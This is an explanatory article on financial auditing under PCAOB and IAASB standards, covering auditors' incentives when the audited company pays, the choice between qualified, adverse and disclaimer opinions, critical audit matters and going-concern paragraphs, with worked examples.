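# Qualified, adverse and going-concern opinions by auditors whom the audited company pays

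## What does a financial auditor do, and why does the audited company pay?

A financial auditor, usually an outside accounting firm, checks the accounts that a company's managers prepare and signs a written opinion on whether they are fair. The accounts include a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, and notes. Investors and lenders, most of whom will never see inside the company, rely on them when deciding whether to buy its shares or lend it money. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates public companies' filings, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets standards for those companies' auditors and inspects them. Before then, the profession largely wrote its own rules, and some of them remained in use long afterward. According to the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB took over the profession's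 general standards as a stopgap in 2003 and adopted a replacement only two decades later.

The audited company hires and pays the auditor, but the auditor's duty is to somebody else. The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 1000* (2024) opens with the auditor's "fundamental obligation to protect investors" and puts this above the auditor's relationship with the client's management and board. The US Supreme Court took the same view, saying that the auditor takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" (quoted in *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight).

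### What an audit can establish

The managers remain responsible for the accounts, and the auditor is responsible only for the opinion. Auditing standards require the auditor to have reasonable assurance, before giving an opinion, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and attaches no percentage to it.

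An audit can't give absolute assurance, partly because the auditor doesn't check everything. A large retailer may record tens of millions of sales a year. The auditor will look at some invoices, count the stock in some warehouses, write to some customers to ask what they owe, and test whether the company's systems would catch mistakes in the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which prescribes the text of a favourable report, requires the auditor to state that the evidence was examined "on a test basis". Accounts also contain estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and an auditor can only judge whether these are sensible. Managers also sometimes lie. The standards require auditors to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty, and not to accept evidence that is less than persuasive.

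So a favourable opinion on accounts that later turn out to be false doesn't prove misconduct. The auditor may have drawn an unlucky sample, been deceived by a good forgery or done careless work, or it may have seen the problem and approved the accounts anyway. These cases are hard for outsiders to tell apart, which matters for the incentives discussed below.

"Material" means large or important enough to influence a reasonable reader's decisions. A $1 million error usually wouldn't be material at a company that earns $1 billion, but it would be at one that earns $1.5 million. Small errors can also be material if they add up, or if one of them, say, turns a loss into a profit. Deciding what is material takes judgment, which leaves room for bargaining. An auditor who wants to avoid a fight can often find a respectable argument that the disputed item is too small to matter.

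An auditor with no material objection gives a clean opinion ("unqualified" in US standards, "unmodified" in international ones). Its central statement is that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results. The opinion covers only the accounts, so a badly run company can get a clean opinion if its accounts present its finances fairly.

### Who hires the auditor

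The auditor's client is formally the company, so in practice someone inside the company chooses the auditor. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, a law-review survey of the problem, note that this has usually been management, whose work the auditor reviews. At listed companies, US law now gives the job to the audit committee, which is made up of board members who hold no management post. The committee appoints the auditor, agrees its fee, oversees its work and can replace it. This separates the auditor from management, though perhaps only weakly. The same survey cites studies in which audit committees often failed to monitor, largely because insiders had influence over them.

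The most obvious reason the company pays for the audit, rather than the readers of its accounts, is that the law requires the company to have one. US securities law has provided since 1934 for independent accountants to certify public companies' annual reports, and the European Union extends the duty to larger private firms. It would also be hard to get readers to pay. A shareholder with one percent of the stock who commissioned a $2 million audit would bear the whole cost and get about one percent of the benefit, while everyone else read the result for free. Thousands of scattered shareholders, some of whom will have sold by next month, would struggle to organize and share the cost.

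The company benefits from an audit because investors pay more for its shares, and lenders charge it less, when they trust its accounts. Honest managers should therefore want someone credible to vouch for those accounts. Companies had audits before any law required them, and Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite a study of British private firms exempted from the requirement, most of which kept their auditor. The fee also comes out of money that ultimately belongs to the shareholders. Who decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year is a bigger problem than whose money pays the fee.

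### DeAngelo's account of the incentive to stay quiet

Economists usually start with a pair of papers by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why an auditor would care about keeping a particular client. As Simunic and Stein (1986) restate the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, it depends on a learning curve. The first audit of a company is expensive because the team has to learn how the client keeps its books and check the opening balances. Later audits cost less. Firms bidding for a new client expect these cheaper years, so competition drives the first-year fee below the first-year cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers the shortfall by charging a little more than cost in later years, which it can do because any rival would have to pay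 the start-up cost again.

Suppose, ignoring interest, that each year's audit costs $1 million to perform, the first year costs an extra $400,000, and the firm expects to keep the client for five years. It charges $1 million for the first year, losing $400,000, then $1.1 million in each of the next four years, and breaks even overall. Economists call the surplus in the later years a quasi-rent, because it looks like excess profit but only repays an earlier outlay. After the first year, the firm can recover the $400,000 only if the client keeps rehiring it, and the client knows this. An auditor who then insists on an unwelcome opinion risks losing that money.

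On this model, the first-year fee is low because later audits are cheaper to perform, and an auditor who had charged full price at the start would still have profitable years to protect. Regulators have sometimes blamed the low fee itself, which therefore seems mistaken.

The companion paper, *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. The field still uses this definition. If an auditor finds 80 percent of the problems and reports half of those, readers learn of 40 percent. Training and effort mostly affect how many problems the auditor finds, while payment by the client most directly affects how many it reports, though an auditor who expects trouble from a discovery may also look less hard.

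The pressure on an auditor to please a client depends on how easily the auditor could replace that client. Smith School of Business' *Client Confusion* describes a time when accountants had more work than they could manage and would readily drop a client. From the mid-1970s, the supply of auditors exceeded demand, and governments began to let firms advertise and solicit each other's clients.

### What an auditor risks by staying quiet

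DeAngelo's answer to the problem was that an auditor also has other clients, who pay for a signature that investors trust. Some of them may leave if the firm is caught shielding one client. Their future fees therefore act as a "collateral bond", as Simunic and Stein report the argument, and a big firm should be more independent because its bond is bigger. Simunic and Stein doubted parts of this argument. They pointed out that nobody had yet shown a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a problem very vague.

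Legal scholars reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They describe the auditor as a gatekeeper, someone who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. They argue that a manager whose job and bonus depend on this year's profit may be very hard to deter, whereas an auditor earns the same fee whatever the profit, so it has little to gain from a lie and a lot to lose. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that reputation alone is such a strong deterrent. They list scandals at Carillion (audited by KPMG), Satyam (PwC), Toshiba (EY) and Abengoa (Deloitte), after which the four largest firms did not lose clients on the scale the theory would predict. They are also unsure whether any large audit firm has ever collapsed from lost reputation alone. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the second-tier firm Laventhol & Horwath after damages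 awards.

Lawsuits may be the more dependable threat. When the drugstore chain Phar-Mor filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992, it had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, and its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed it. A federal jury unanimously found the firm liable to a group of investors, according to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Such liability makes it expensive for an auditor to keep quiet about a misstatement, though it can also fall on an auditor who failed to notice one.

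Auditors must also hold a licence where they are based and, to audit public companies, register with the PCAOB. If the PCAOB revokes a firm's registration, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), clients can no longer include the firm's reports in new filings, even reports it signed earlier, and another firm will generally have to re-audit the same accounts. PCAOB inspectors can also examine an audit even if the client has not collapsed. Neither check is fully reliable. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez mention that KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for, among other things, illicit use of the PCAOB's own data, and that prosecutors in a 2005 tax-shelter case pursued individual KPMG partners but not the firm.

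### A small calculation

These pressures can go into one comparison. Let *q* be the future value of the client, *d* the chance that dissent loses it, *p* the chance that silence later comes to light, and *H* the harm to the auditor if it does. On money alone, dissent pays when

*d* × *q* < *p* × *H*.

If *q* is the $400,000 from the earlier example and *d* is one half, the expected gain from silence is $200,000. The other side of the comparison depends heavily on who the auditor is. The figures below are again invented.

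| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Other clients, each worth $400,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss if some of them leave | $8 million (2% leave) | $0.8 million (20% leave) |
| Damages and penalties | $10 million | $1 million (all it can pay) |
| Total harm, *H* | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| Expected loss if *p* is 5% | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Value of *p* above which dissent pays | 1.1% | 11% |

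At a 5 percent chance of exposure, the large firm should speak up, but the small one should not if it cares only about money. This is DeAngelo's point about size. But if the client also buys consulting work and is worth ten times as much, the large firm's threshold rises to 11 percent as well, so at 5 percent it too would gain financially by staying silent.

In a large firm, however, the local office contracts with the client, runs the audit and issues the report, so the office's incentives matter as well as the firm's. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 499 local offices of the biggest US audit firms. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2 percent of the firm's business, but the average client made up around 8 percent of its office's. Losing a big client can mean staff cuts and lower pay for the partners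 in that office. Suppose an office bears the whole loss of a departing client but only a tenth of the $18 million harm from a scandal. Its threshold is then 11 percent, which gives it the same incentives as the small firm. One tenth may be too low, since earlier research that Reynolds and Francis cite found that offices behind deficient audits had more trouble keeping and winning clients than the firm's other offices. In their own data, for 1996, Reynolds and Francis found no sign of leniency towards large clients.

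The theory doesn't settle whether an auditor will dissent when the client is paying, but it identifies four quantities that someone could try to change: how much the client is worth to the auditor, how likely the auditor is to lose the client by dissenting, how likely the auditor's silence is to be discovered, and how much discovery would harm the auditor. Auditing's rule-makers have tried to change all four. They have also taken the less common step of prescribing the opinions an auditor can give, from a clean opinion to a statement that the accounts are not fairly presented, and much of the wording.

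Fixed wording might help because an auditor who wants to keep a client happy has to sign the standard clean opinion instead of writing a vague report, and investors' lawyers can later compare that opinion with the auditor's working papers. A replacement auditor also works under the same standards, so the client should gain less by dismissing the first one. Fixed wording could also backfire. If the only negative opinions available are drastic, clients will fight harder to avoid them and auditors will hesitate longer before giving them. Auditors have been paid by the companies they audit and have used fixed wording for decades, so their record can help show whether a paid assessor will say no and whether agreeing on the words in advance helps. The outside organisations that now test AI developers' models, often through access that the developer itself grants, have no comparable standard wording.

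## How do auditing standards grade an auditor's disagreement?

An auditor who disagrees with a company's accounts has three negative opinions to choose from. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except for a stated matter. An adverse opinion means that the accounts, taken as a whole, are not fair. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually because evidence is missing. Auditors of US public companies choose among these under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017). Auditors in many other countries use *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The two standards usually lead to the same opinion, but they differ on clients that withhold evidence.

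The company normally hears about a negative opinion before anyone else. The IAASB requires an auditor who expects to give one to tell the board, or whoever else oversees management, the reasons and the planned wording. The board can then explain further, dispute the facts or have the accounts corrected. The auditor no longer has to object to a misstatement once the company corrects it, so a published objection usually concerns something the company could not or would not fix. The advance notice also gives the company a chance to press for a milder opinion.

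### Is something wrong, or is evidence missing?

The auditor first has to decide what kind of problem it has. One kind is a misstatement, a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It may be a wrong amount, an item in the wrong category or a missing note. The PCAOB calls this a departure from generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules.

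Auditors call missing evidence a scope limitation. A government may have seized the records, the company may have hired the auditor after the year-end stock count, or management may refuse to let the auditor write to customers. If the auditor can get adequate evidence another way, the auditor has no limitation to report. For instance, an auditor who missed the count might count the stock later and work back through the sales and deliveries since year-end.

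If an auditor believes the accounts depart materially from the rules, the PCAOB forbids it to use that belief as grounds for a disclaimer. Without this ban, an auditor worried about losing a client could claim it was unable to judge accounts it already knew were wrong.

An unknown future doesn't count as missing evidence either. Suppose a customer is suing the company for $3 million and the trial is next year. Nobody can have conclusive evidence of the result yet, so the auditor asks whether the available evidence supports management's estimate and its description of the case. If it does, a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate. If management has an important letter from its lawyers and won't hand it over, the auditor has a scope limitation. If the auditor has seen the evidence and finds the estimate unreasonable, there is a possible misstatement. The IAASB makes one exception, for "extremely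 rare" cases in which several uncertainties could interact. If the auditor then can't form an overall opinion, it must disclaim one, even if it has enough evidence about each uncertainty.

### How much does it matter?

The auditor next decides whether the problem is material. Auditors usually start from a monetary amount, but the PCAOB treats size as only one factor. An auditor must also consider, for example, how important the item is to the business, since inventory matters more to a manufacturer than to a law firm. If evidence is missing, the auditor has to estimate how large an undetected error could be.

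An immaterial problem leaves the opinion clean. If the problem is material, the auditor asks whether it is also pervasive, meaning so widespread or fundamental that an exception for one item would not be enough. Under the IAASB's definition, an effect is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, it

- is not confined to specific parts of the accounts;
- is confined to specific parts, but these are or could be a substantial proportion of the accounts; or
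- concerns disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding.

The answers to these questions determine the opinion:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The IAASB publishes this table, and the PCAOB reaches much the same result without a separate test for pervasiveness. Under AS 3105, the spread of a misstatement is one factor in judging how material it is, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion when the accounts "taken as a whole" are not presented fairly. Neither board sets a percentage at which a material problem becomes pervasive.

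Two of the IAASB's model reports show how this judgment changes the opinion. In both, the auditor can't examine one business in which the company has invested. In the first report, the business is a foreign company whose possible effect on the accounts is material but limited, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion. In the second, it is a joint venture that makes up over 90 percent of the group's net assets. That leaves little for the auditor to vouch for, so the auditor disclaims an opinion.

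### One company, four opinions

Suppose a maker of garden tools reports a pre-tax profit of $10 million, and its auditor sets materiality at $0.5 million. The sentences below are shortened versions of what the auditor might sign under US rules.

**A $0.3 million error.** The company forgot to record a $0.3 million repair bill and won't reopen its books to add it. The correct profit is $9.7 million. If this is the only error, the auditor can sign a clean opinion:

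> In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the Company's financial position, results and cash flows.

The auditor doesn't mention the bill, because "in all material respects" allows for immaterial errors. But if the auditor also found that the company had overstated its sales by $0.25 million, the errors would total $0.55 million, which is above the limit. The bill might also be material on its own if, say, recording it would put the company in breach of a bank loan.

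**A $1.2 million inventory overstatement.** The company values its unsold lawnmowers at what they cost, although they would now sell for $1.2 million less. The accounting rules require it to write them down, which would reduce its profit to $8.8 million. The error is more than twice the materiality figure, but it affects only inventory, cost of sales, tax and the totals that depend on them. A reader who knew the amount could correct the accounts with a pencil. The auditor therefore gives a qualified opinion:

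> In our opinion, except for the effects of the inventory overstatement described in the next paragraph, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the Company's financial position, results and cash flows.

The next paragraph gives the amounts. At a 25 percent tax rate, inventory and pre-tax profit would each be $1.2 million lower, tax $0.3 million lower, and net income $0.9 million lower.

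The company could also write off $0.8 million and refuse to write off more. The remaining $0.4 million would be below the materiality figure, so on size alone the auditor could give a clean opinion. The two sides can therefore bargain over the size of the write-off.

**A subsidiary left out.** The company omits a subsidiary that lost $14 million. Including it would turn the $10 million profit into a $4 million loss, ignoring any trade between the two businesses. It would also change the figures for sales, wages, debt and cash. An exception for one item won't do here, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion:

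> In our opinion, because of the omission of the subsidiary described in the next paragraph, the financial statements do not present fairly the Company's financial position, results or cash flows.

An auditor can give an adverse opinion without knowing the exact size of the misstatement. In the IAASB's model adverse opinion, which also concerns an omitted subsidiary, the auditor states that the effects have not been determined. If the auditor had to produce a figure first, a company could avoid the opinion by not calculating the effects.

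**Records destroyed.** A fire destroys the company's sales and purchase records, along with the backups. The auditor contacts the bank, customers and suppliers, but can't reconstruct enough of the year. The reported $10 million profit may be correct, and the auditor has no way of knowing:

> We do not express an opinion on the financial statements. Because a fire destroyed the Company's accounting records, we could not obtain enough evidence to support one.

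The auditor also has to write that the company "engaged" it to audit the accounts, since it can't claim to have audited them. If the fire had destroyed only the records for $0.8 million of spare parts, the possible error would be material but contained, and a qualified opinion would be enough.

### When the client withholds the evidence

A fire can destroy evidence by accident, but management may also keep evidence from the auditor on purpose. Suppose the tool company bars the auditor from a warehouse that supposedly holds $1.2 million of stock. If the warehouse were empty, the overstatement would be $1.2 million, the same as in the lawnmower case.

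If management restricts the auditor's access to evidence, the IAASB's rules require the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If there is none, and the possible error is material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion.

The PCAOB is stricter about restrictions that the client imposes. If one significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. "Significantly" and "ordinarily" leave room for an auditor to argue that a restriction on one small warehouse doesn't qualify. Still, a US auditor has to consider who caused the gap in the evidence as well as how large it is.

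I think the stricter rule has the better incentives.

A company that knew its accounts were badly wrong might hide the evidence and accept a qualified opinion, since showing it would bring an adverse one. The company gains much less from this if hiding evidence ordinarily leads to a disclaimer. Management also chooses what to withhold, so the part the auditor can't see may well be worse than the rest. The IAASB partly recognises this, noting that such a restriction may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud and whether it is willing to keep the client.

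If the possible effects are pervasive, the IAASB tells the auditor to withdraw from the audit if that is lawful and practicable, and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may disclaim first and then withdraw. Investors may learn less from a withdrawal than from a disclaimer, which gives the auditor's reasons in print, even though withdrawal sounds tougher. An auditor who withdraws must tell the board about any misstatements it found that would have led to a negative opinion, and the law may also require it to inform regulators or the company's owners.

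A restriction can look reasonable. Shops and hospitals sometimes hire specialist firms to count their stock, and the company might suggest that the auditor use that count instead of doing its own. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 23* allows the auditor to do less counting then, but the auditor must still make or watch some counts itself. Any limit on the auditor's judgment about how much contact it needs with the stock is a scope restriction.

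### How the standards control the wording

Under PCAOB rules, a qualified opinion should contain the word "except" or "exception". The board rules out "subject to" as not "clear or forceful enough", and the IAASB rejects it for the same reason. If an auditor wrote that the accounts were fair "subject to the valuation of inventory", a reader might take this for a routine caveat. "Except for" makes it plainer that the auditor does not accept the inventory figure. The PCAOB also bans saying that accounts are fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1". The notes are already part of the accounts, so a reader could easily miss the auditor's objection.

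When an auditor qualifies its opinion because evidence is missing, the exception must refer to the accounts rather than to the audit. The auditor may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit". It must say that the missing evidence might have shown that the figures needed adjustment, which tells investors why the gap in evidence matters.

The auditor must give all its substantive reasons directly after the opinion paragraph. For a misstatement, it must also give the main effects on the company's financial position, results and cash flows, if practicable. "Practicable" means that the figures are reasonably obtainable from the company's records and that the auditor wouldn't have to take over management's job of preparing the accounts. If nobody can reasonably determine the effects, the auditor must say so. If the company has left out a required disclosure,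 such as a lawsuit, the auditor should generally supply the missing information itself where practicable.

The IAASB requires the auditor to put the type of opinion in the heading, such as "Adverse Opinion", and to explain it under "Basis for Adverse Opinion". In the PCAOB's model reports, qualified and adverse opinions both keep the neutral heading "Opinion on the Financial Statements", and only a disclaimer has a different heading. Someone skimming a US report could miss an adverse opinion, so the international format seems better on this point.

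Both boards also stop the auditor from softening a severe opinion with favorable comments. An auditor who has given an adverse opinion on the accounts can't add that the cash balance is fine. In a disclaimer, the PCAOB tells the auditor not to list the procedures it did carry out, since a long list could overshadow the refusal to give an opinion. The IAASB requires the auditor to describe every matter it knows of that would have led to a negative opinion, not just the most serious one.

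An auditor's objection can remain on the record after the company changes auditors. Companies usually show last year's figures beside this year's. If another firm audited last year's figures and the company doesn't include that firm's report, the PCAOB requires the new auditor to state what type of opinion the previous firm gave and, if it wasn't clean, why. The company can get a clean opinion on the old figures by correcting them, but the auditor that changes its opinion must disclose the earlier one.

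The auditor still writes its own explanation, and the IAASB accepts that uniform wording may not be possible there. The auditor also decides whether the problem is material and pervasive, but after that it has little freedom to make a serious objection sound minor. That decision matters especially for US public companies, because the SEC generally refuses accounts with a qualified opinion.

### Critical and key audit matters

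For decades, a company with simple accounts and one whose auditor
had argued for weeks before accepting a single estimate could get the same clean report. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017) describes a report that had changed little since the 1940s, although investors kept asking to hear more from auditors. The PCAOB responded by keeping the pass/fail opinion and adding a section on "critical audit matters". The requirement applied to the largest companies for financial years ending on or after June 30, 2019, and to most others about eighteen months later.

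The PCAOB defines a critical audit matter as one that the auditor discussed, or had to discuss, with the audit committee, that relates to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The auditor must identify each matter, explain why it was chosen, describe how the audit dealt with it and point to the relevant part of the accounts. The international equivalent is a "key audit matter", which is one of the matters the auditor considers most significant in its audit.

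The value of the unsold lawnmowers depends on next summer's prices, which are hard to predict. If the auditor tests the company's forecasts and accepts its figure, it can give a clean opinion and describe the valuation as a critical audit matter. If it concludes that the figure is $1.2 million too high, it must qualify the opinion. The PCAOB states that critical audit matters are "not a substitute" for a negative opinion, and it bans wording that could be taken to qualify the clean one. The auditor must also tell readers that these matters do not alter its opinion "in any way". Most audits should produce at least one critical audit matter, so one in a report isn't in itself a warning. The going-concern paragraph also leaves the opinion clean, but it warns readers that the company may not survive.

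The IAASB bans the key audit matters section from a disclaimer unless the law requires it, because a careful discussion of other topics could make the accounts look more credible than they are. The PCAOB doesn't require critical audit matters with a disclaimer or an adverse opinion.

It is less clear how much readers learn from these sections. Before the rule, according to the SEC's notice, some investors expected the sections to help them price risk, question managers and vote on the auditor's appointment. Many companies and some smaller audit firms objected that the sections might only repeat what the company had already disclosed. The final rule gives some support to that worry, because the PCAOB doesn't expect an auditor to reveal unpublished information about the company unless this is necessary to explain the matter or how the auditor addressed it. A cautious auditor can therefore add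 little to what the company's own notes already say.

One good example comes from Meta's accounts for 2025. Meta had a stake in a venture building a data centre in Louisiana, and its auditor, EY, had to judge whether the venture's assets and debts belonged on Meta's balance sheet. Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, explained that the answer depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affected the venture's results. Investors couldn't check this because the contracts weren't public, but EY had read them. The PCAOB's investor advisory group chose EY's account as one of the three most useful audit matters of the year. Usvyatsky, who had nominated it, still found that EY left out details of the venture's structure that investors would need. She also complained that auditors often use generic language and repeat similar descriptions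 year after year. The group chose from only 14 nominations, made by nine people, and its choice of the best examples doesn't show how useful a typical one is.

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a guide for firms that audit smaller public companies, lists common failings that the board's inspectors found. Some firms had not considered all the matters they should have, and some had not accurately described how they addressed a matter in the audit. An investor could not detect either failing by reading the audit report.

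Audit committees seem to pay attention to critical audit matters. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports on interviews with more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, 90 percent of whom had discussed these matters with their auditors. Most called the discussions robust. But the chairs already hear about the difficult parts of an audit directly, so their interest is weak evidence that outside investors learn anything new.

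The average number of critical audit matters per report has kept falling. Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* that the PCAOB wants to find out why, and whether to try to make the sections more useful. Auditors may have stopped listing matters that were never very difficult, or they may have learned how little they can get away with disclosing. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, advised the board against a new standard-setting project on the subject (CAQ (2026)).

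## What does a going-concern opinion say, and when is it required?

Managers normally prepare accounts on the going-concern assumption, which is that the company will stay in business for the foreseeable future, using its equipment, collecting what customers owe it and paying its debts as they fall due. Many of the figures depend on this assumption. For example, if a company's machines cost $8 million and have half their working life left, the balance sheet shows them at $4 million. That is reasonable if the company will use them for years, but if it closes next month, a dealer might pay only $500,000 for them. Closing also creates new debts, such as severance pay and penalties for broken leases. If a company is about to fail, its accounts can therefore badly mislead a lender even when every line is correct.

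Auditors give going-concern opinions to companies that may or may not survive. The accounts still assume that the company will survive, but the auditor warns readers that it has substantial doubt about this. A company that is certain to close must instead prepare its accounts on the liquidation basis, which values assets at roughly what they would sell for.

### How a US auditor reaches "substantial doubt"

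Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the auditor of a US public company must consider in every audit whether there is substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue as a going concern. The auditor doesn't have to design special tests for this, because the PCAOB expects ordinary audit work, such as reading board minutes, checking whether the company has kept to its loan agreements and asking its lawyers about lawsuits, to reveal the warning signs. These include repeated losses, a missed loan payment, suppliers who stop giving credit, a strike and the loss of a main customer. The auditor weighs them together, since a year of losses matters much more at a company whose overdraft expires in June than at one with plenty of cash.

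If the signs raise substantial doubt, the auditor examines how management plans to deal with them. The plan is usually to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or find new shareholders. The auditor must judge whether it would be enough and whether management can carry it out. For example, a plan to sell a warehouse is little help if a loan agreement forbids the sale or nobody wants the building. The auditor must gather evidence on the most important parts of the plan and pay close attention to forecasts that differ from past results. It also compares management's earlier forecasts with what actually happened.

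If substantial doubt remains after this, the auditor adds a paragraph with its own heading immediately after the opinion. The PCAOB doesn't define "substantial" as a percentage, so two careful auditors could disagree about the same company.

A going-concern paragraph must include the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and the auditor may not make its conclusion conditional. It can't write, for instance, that there is substantial doubt "unless the Company is able to obtain financial support". A company in trouble would prefer that wording because it suggests the doubt hasn't arisen yet. But by this stage the auditor has already considered the chances of support, and it must state whether it still has substantial doubt.

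An auditor who decides that there is no substantial doubt doesn't have to mention going concern in its report. The PCAOB warns readers not to treat this silence as assurance. Auditors can't predict the future, and a lawsuit or a flood can ruin a healthy company, so a failure within a year of a report without the warning doesn't in itself show that the audit was inadequate. This also makes it fairly safe for an auditor who would rather not upset a client to leave the warning out.

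### How far ahead do the auditor and management look?

The auditor looks no more than one year beyond the date of the accounts, but management has to look further. In 2014, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, required managers to make their own assessment. That assessment covers the year after the company issues the accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020).

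Suppose a company's financial year ends on December 31, 2025, and it issues its accounts on March 15, 2026. The auditor's period ends on December 31, 2026, and management's on March 15, 2027. Management would have to take into account a large loan due in February 2027, but the due date is outside the auditor's period.

Management also has to make its assessment in two steps, according to BDO's *Going Concern Assessments*. It first asks whether there would be substantial doubt if it ignored any plan it hasn't fully carried out by the day it issues the accounts. If so, it then considers whether those plans would remove the doubt. *Going‐Concern Reporting Now an Accounting Requirement* notes that management may have to disclose the problem even if the plans would remove the doubt. An investor can therefore learn of such a problem from the notes to the accounts when the auditor's report doesn't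 mention it.

After the FASB issued its rule, the PCAOB told auditors to keep using the existing auditing standard, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Managers can therefore disclose substantial doubt while the auditor adds no warning. *Management Going Concern Reporting by Firms Whose Auditors Are Not Concerned* (2023) studies such companies.

Audits of private US companies follow different standards, written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA revised its going-concern standard in 2017 to align it with the FASB's rule, according to O'Reilly's *AU-C 570 The Auditor's Consideration of an Entity's Ability to Continue*.

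### Why does the opinion usually stay clean?

An auditor who thinks a company may go bankrupt this year will usually still sign a clean opinion, because the accounts can be fair if they disclose that the company may not survive. A note to the accounts should describe the losses or debts behind the doubt, how serious management thinks they are, and what it plans to do about them. The auditor then adds a paragraph to the audit report that refers readers to that note.

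If the company leaves the doubt out or explains it inadequately, its accounts break the accounting rules. The auditor may then have to give a qualified or adverse opinion.

US public companies have a strong reason to avoid this, because the SEC generally refuses such opinions. Under its staff's manual, which PwC's *4230.1 Going Concern Modifications* reproduces, going-concern problems are no exception, but a clean report with a going-concern paragraph is acceptable. The SEC describes the manual as informal guidance rather than a rule, but a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. So once the auditor has concluded that there is substantial doubt, management has little to gain by refusing to write the note. Managers can still argue that the doubt isn't substantial, and most of the bargaining is probably over that question.

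### A $20 million loan due in August

Suppose an electric-bicycle maker has $9 million in cash at the end of December 2025. It spends $1 million a month more than it takes in, and it must repay a $20 million bank loan at the end of August. Its auditor signs the report in mid-March.

**No refinancing.** By the end of August, the company will have spent $8 million of its cash, leaving $1 million to repay a $20 million loan. Management is talking to two lenders, but neither has committed itself. The auditor would almost certainly conclude that there is substantial doubt. If the notes explain the position properly, the opinion is clean, and the added paragraph might read:

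> The Company has made losses for three years and cannot repay a $20 million loan due in August 2026 from its own funds. As discussed in Note 2, these conditions raise substantial doubt about the Company's ability to continue as a going concern. The accounts do not include any adjustments for the possibility that it fails.

The last sentence tells a lender that the balance sheet still values the factory and the unsold bicycles as if the company will survive.

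**Committed refinancing.** Suppose that in February a bank signs a binding agreement to replace the old loan with a three-year loan of $20 million. This removes the August deadline, but the company is still losing $1 million a month and will run out of cash at the end of September. The doubt remains unless the company has another credible plan.

If the bank commits $30 million instead, the company can repay the old loan and keep $10 million. Ignoring interest, it would have $7 million at the end of December 2026, when the auditor's period ends, and $4.5 million in mid-March 2027, when management's period ends. The auditor would read the agreement for conditions the company might fail to meet, such as minimum sales, and might ask the bank to confirm the terms. If the auditor is satisfied, it can give a clean opinion without the going-concern paragraph.

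The new loan counts even though the bank signed it after the financial year ended, because the auditor considers events up to the date of its report. A company in trouble therefore has a strong incentive to get a lender to sign before that date.

**No refinancing, and no disclosure.** Suppose the company has no new loan and management refuses to mention any doubt, fearing that suppliers will demand cash. If the notes give the loan's due date and the history of losses but omit the doubt, the auditor might decide that a qualified opinion is enough. If the notes omit all of this, an adverse opinion seems right, because a reader could mistake a company less than six months from default for a healthy one.

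### From "subject to" to "substantial doubt"

Auditors used to give this kind of warning by qualifying their opinion. The SEC objected to the practice in *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (February 1970). It quoted a report on a company that had made substantial losses for almost five years. The auditor had found the accounts fair "subject to the Company's ability to attain profitable operations" or raise more capital.

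The SEC explained its reasoning in the full text, which it later reprinted (SEC, 1976). The accounts assumed that the company would continue operating, but the auditor's doubts about this were so serious that it was unclear whether the accounts should have been prepared on that assumption. The SEC therefore questioned whether the auditor had really certified them.

The SEC was particularly concerned about people buying newly issued shares. If the company was going to fail anyway, their money might go to its existing creditors. The SEC announced that it would treat a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public, as defective if the auditor had qualified its opinion because of going-concern doubt. The company would first have to arrange its finances to remove the immediate threat of failure, and rewording the auditor's report would not be enough.

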